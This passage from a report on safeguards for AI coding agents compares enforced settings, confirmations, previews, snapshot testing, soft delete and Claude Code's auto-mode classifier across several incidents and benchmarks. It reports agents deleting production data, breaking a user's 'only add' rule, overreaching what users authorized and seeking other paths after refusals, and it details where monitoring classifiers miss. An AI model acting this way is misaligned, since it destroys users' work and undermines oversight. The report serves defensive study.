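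A rule enforced by a setting outside the model's context works whether or not the model remembers or follows the instruction. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the agent ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of its context, with some overlap. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. The setting must therefore also cover other ways of achieving the forbidden effect.

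### Pausing for a person

An approval prompt usually comes from the program that runs the agent. A confirmation enforced by the database host, shop or mail service is stronger because it applies no matter which program sends the request. The service holds the request until the user agrees through a channel that the agent can't use, as Crane had called for. Jarmak contrasts effective gates with advisory reviews, which can record a refusal without blocking the action. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, user confirmation prevented all harm, but the user was simulated and never got tired.

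A preview shows an action's effects before they become permanent. Abdelwahab says that Railway users, for example, can collect changes to a project and review the differences before deploying them.

The wording of a command may reveal little about its effects. `make clean` runs a cleanup routine stored in the project, which could delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore built Caper, a program that tries out each command first:

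1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and records changed files, attempted connections and any secrets that the command read.
3. A separate language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

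Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 programming tasks in which a careless approach would do damage. Harm occurred in 6.7 percent of the tasks with Caper, 14.8 percent with Claude Code's auto mode, and 19.7 percent without any approval. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 14.8 percent figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

The Caper researchers also built 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage, each with a harmless twin that used the same command. When the approving model read only the conversation, it blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. When it also read a report of the command's effects, it blocked 1.0 percent. This is good evidence that a check should examine what a command does as well as how it is written. But Caper can't undo effects on a remote server, which is where PocketOS's database was.

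### Revealing and reversing damage

An automatic comparison records a system's state before and after each step and raises an alarm if something unexpected has changed. It can count database rows, list files, or compare code with the version before the task.

Soft delete has to cover every route to deletion. Railway's deletion delay did not do so before the PocketOS incident. The recoverable copy must also be out of the agent's reach, and Craig's Git history was not.

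Damage can be undone only if someone notices it in time. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and holds all changes until the user accepts them. In their test, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. When Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks, 35.3 percent ended in harm, compared with 7.8 percent for Caper. YoloFS may offer more protection than this result suggests, since a user could still reject the changes in the final review.

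### The checks applied to six cases

The table shows whether each check would have worked if someone had set it up properly beforehand. A blocking check counts as working if it would have stopped the damage, and a confirmation or preview if the user would have seen the problem and refused. A comparison counts as working if it would have raised an alarm within minutes, and soft delete if the user could have restored the data. The entries are judgments, because nobody can rerun the original sessions.

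| Check | Replit | OpenClaw | PocketOS | Claude Code (Craig) | Operator | "Only add" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials, least privilege | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Confinement to a folder, real paths resolved | No | No | Maybe | Yes | No | No |
| User's or product's rule as an enforced setting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation enforced by the system holding the data | Yes | Yes | Maybe | No | Yes | Maybe |
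| Preview of changes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison before and after each step | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft delete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

PocketOS has the most uncertain entries. Separate credentials would have worked only if the agent had found no stronger token, and Railway offered no token limited to managing domains. Confinement would have helped if the token was in a file outside the agent's folder, but Crane doesn't say where the file was. If a confirmation request or preview had shown only the volume's ID, Crane might have taken it for a staging volume and approved the deletion. A request that included the words "production database" would almost certainly have stopped him. No program could have enforced PocketOS's rule against guessing. Soft delete is the only definite "Yes" in the PocketOS column because it would have worked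 whatever the agent or Crane believed about the volume.

A Windows account that could read Craig's live project but not change it would have been enough, since the agent only needed to copy the originals. Turning his instruction into a setting would have helped only if the program also resolved real paths, because the script appeared to stay inside the copy. A confirmation request would probably have failed too, because he wanted the old copy rebuilt and would have had good reason to approve its deletion. A preview might have worked if it showed the total number of files to be deleted. The copy held 7,332 files of its own, so a plan to delete 55,550 should have looked wrong.

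Whether a preview would have caught the Replit deletion depends on which command deleted the data. Drizzle reportedly found no changes to make, so its preview might have shown nothing alarming. For OpenClaw, the mail service could have given the agent permission to read messages but not move them. The agent could then still have suggested deletions, which was all Yue had asked for.

Confining the agent to the project would not have prevented the "only add" violation, because the settings file was inside the project. Making existing files read-only while allowing new ones would have enforced the developer's rule, but it might also have blocked small edits needed to connect the new code. Requiring the developer's approval for changes to the repository would have helped only if the developer had noticed the edit. With a shop account that had no saved card, Operator could have seen prices but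 not paid.

### Counting Replit's records

Suppose that Replit had counted the executives in Lemkin's database after every command. If the push deleted them, the counts would have looked like this:

| The agent's command | Executives afterwards | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a page | 1,206 | None |
| Run the tests | 1,206 | None |
| Push the schema | 0 | 1,206 records missing |

The alarm would have gone off at once, but too late to prevent the loss, because the count ran after the records were gone. Lemkin would have known which command to investigate and could have started the rollback that evening. If he was away, the alarm would have needed to go to his phone rather than the chat.

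A record count can also miss a serious loss. If the agent had replaced the 1,206 real executives with 1,206 invented ones, the total would have stayed the same. Replit could have compared the records themselves, but on an ordinary working day every legitimate edit would trigger an alarm. This comparison is much more practical during a freeze, when any change is suspect.

The same comparison can prevent damage if it runs on a disposable copy. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a routine database migration, but the command would also delete three tables. Caper recorded that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

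### Approval prompts and fatigue

Many coding agents rely on approval prompts, but people approve almost all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an approval rate of 97 percent, and Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

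In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while testers rejected six that auto mode had allowed. Both missed the remaining 110.

The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Lemkin or Crane, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

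Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. But people do object when they have something substantial to review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but a plan at least describes what the agent intends to do.

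Many approval prompts show only a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies raw single-line commands as the least informative prompts. A user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` can't judge it without reading the script. Grigorev had the same problem with `terraform destroy`. A list of the resources it would delete would have included his live course platform.

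Users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals turn into "click-through theater".

#### How many prompts per harmful action

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the agent asks for approval before each one. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day will see a harmful action about once every ten working days. If they catch 5 percent of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, they will stop one about every 200 working days and approve the other 19 out of 20.

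The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and real rates vary with the task. But the calculation shows why adding prompts for harmless actions can make a person less likely to stop a harmful one.

### How Claude Code's automatic mode judges actions

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. It also allows edits inside the project, because the user can normally review them through version control. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

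The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why so the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user how to proceed.

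Anthropic tested this process on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The process wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions, compared with 8.5 percent for the first stage alone. It missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, which are dangerous steps beyond what the user had authorized. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The 89 percent success rate in the experiment with paid testers is consistent with this because those commands were clearly dangerous.

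In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't authorize overwriting the code's shared history. Grigorev's approval of the destroy command could have misled a classifier in the same way. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test in which automated permission systems also missed some dangerous actions when given deliberately ambiguous prompts.

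These error rates can be applied to the earlier example. Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and that a person reviews only what the classifier blocks:

| | Person reviews every action | Person reviews only blocked actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to review | 100,000 | About 483 |
| Harmful actions among them | 100 | 83 |
| Requests per harmful action | 1,000 | About 6 |
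| Harmful actions that the person never sees | 0 | 17 |

Auto mode doesn't normally send every blocked action to the user. If it did, a reviewer with 483 requests could give each one far more attention, but could do nothing about the 17 harmful actions that the classifier had allowed.

Auto mode would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent, since Anthropic's default rules block searches through stored credentials for a usable token. It would have helped less in the "only add" case, because edits inside the project don't go to the classifier. It might also have allowed Craig's script, which appeared to delete only the old copy. The classifier would not have received any earlier command output that identified the junctions. Anthropic had begun making auto mode the default for individual plans in August, the month before Craig's loss, but the published accounts don't appear to mention which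 mode he used.

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode later became the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production.

### Vague instructions and permission settings

Clearer instructions take less work than new controls, and two benchmarks show how much they may help. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 tasks of the kind that keep software services running, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. Five combinations of agent and model then did the tasks with confirmation turned off, and a program checked what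 had changed in each system.

The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs, depending on the combination, and in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. How precisely the prompt identified the target mattered most. When it named a unique target, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6 percent. The agent had no reliable way to identify the target in those runs, so the low figure mainly reflects agents guessing when they should have asked.

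Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or production system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 percent), so users can't rely on an agent to become more careful as the stakes rise. The tests used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4, and stronger models may behave differently.

Qu and colleagues measured overreach in about 7,500 runs, using 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, they gave Claude Code each task with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. The agent overreached in 0 to 3.9 percent of runs with the statement and 15.8 to 21.1 percent without it, depending on the model. Stating limits can therefore help, even though it doesn't block any actions. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage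 points for the one model they checked, so the benefit in everyday work may be much smaller.

Permission settings seemed to matter more. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs with the three models that all the products shared. The other products ran with permissive settings and overreached in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands and 27.7 percent in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although the researchers left out its runs that timed out.

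*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, weakens this ranking. It found overreach in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs, and the highest rate, 57.2 percent, came from OpenHands with the model GLM-5. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the follow-up deliberately steered runs towards scenarios that had triggered overreach. Still, a product that asks more often in one test isn't necessarily safe with every model and task.

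Better wording would have done little for Lemkin or Craig, whose instructions were already clear, but it could help against overreach.

### The cost in speed

The main objection to strict checks is that they take up the time people use agents to save. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Under auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

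The usual reply is that only irreversible actions need a strict check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Low-risk actions proceed automatically, a fixed rule blocks the most dangerous ones, and a person decides on the rest. Abdelwahab gives similar advice: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

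This could remove nearly all the prompts. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about an Anthropic study, 0.8 percent of agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, a person would review eight of every 1,000 actions. The figure is secondhand, and an agent that manages servers probably takes irreversible actions more often than one that edits code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that, in practice, Claude Code showed 84 percent fewer prompts when it automatically approved commands inside a sandbox.

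Deciding which actions are irreversible is difficult. Before the PocketOS incident, a deletion was final through Railway's API but not in its dashboard, and an agent could not have told this from the word "delete". The system that holds the data is better placed to decide, because it determines whether a deletion is final.

Some reversible actions also need a check. The developer with the "only add" rule could restore the code but could not undo the live service's downtime. Public screenshots, purchases and messages to customers need a check for the same reason, even if someone can later take down the image, refund the purchase or apologize.

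Soft delete avoids much of the conflict between speed and safety, because it adds no prompt and does not delay the agent.
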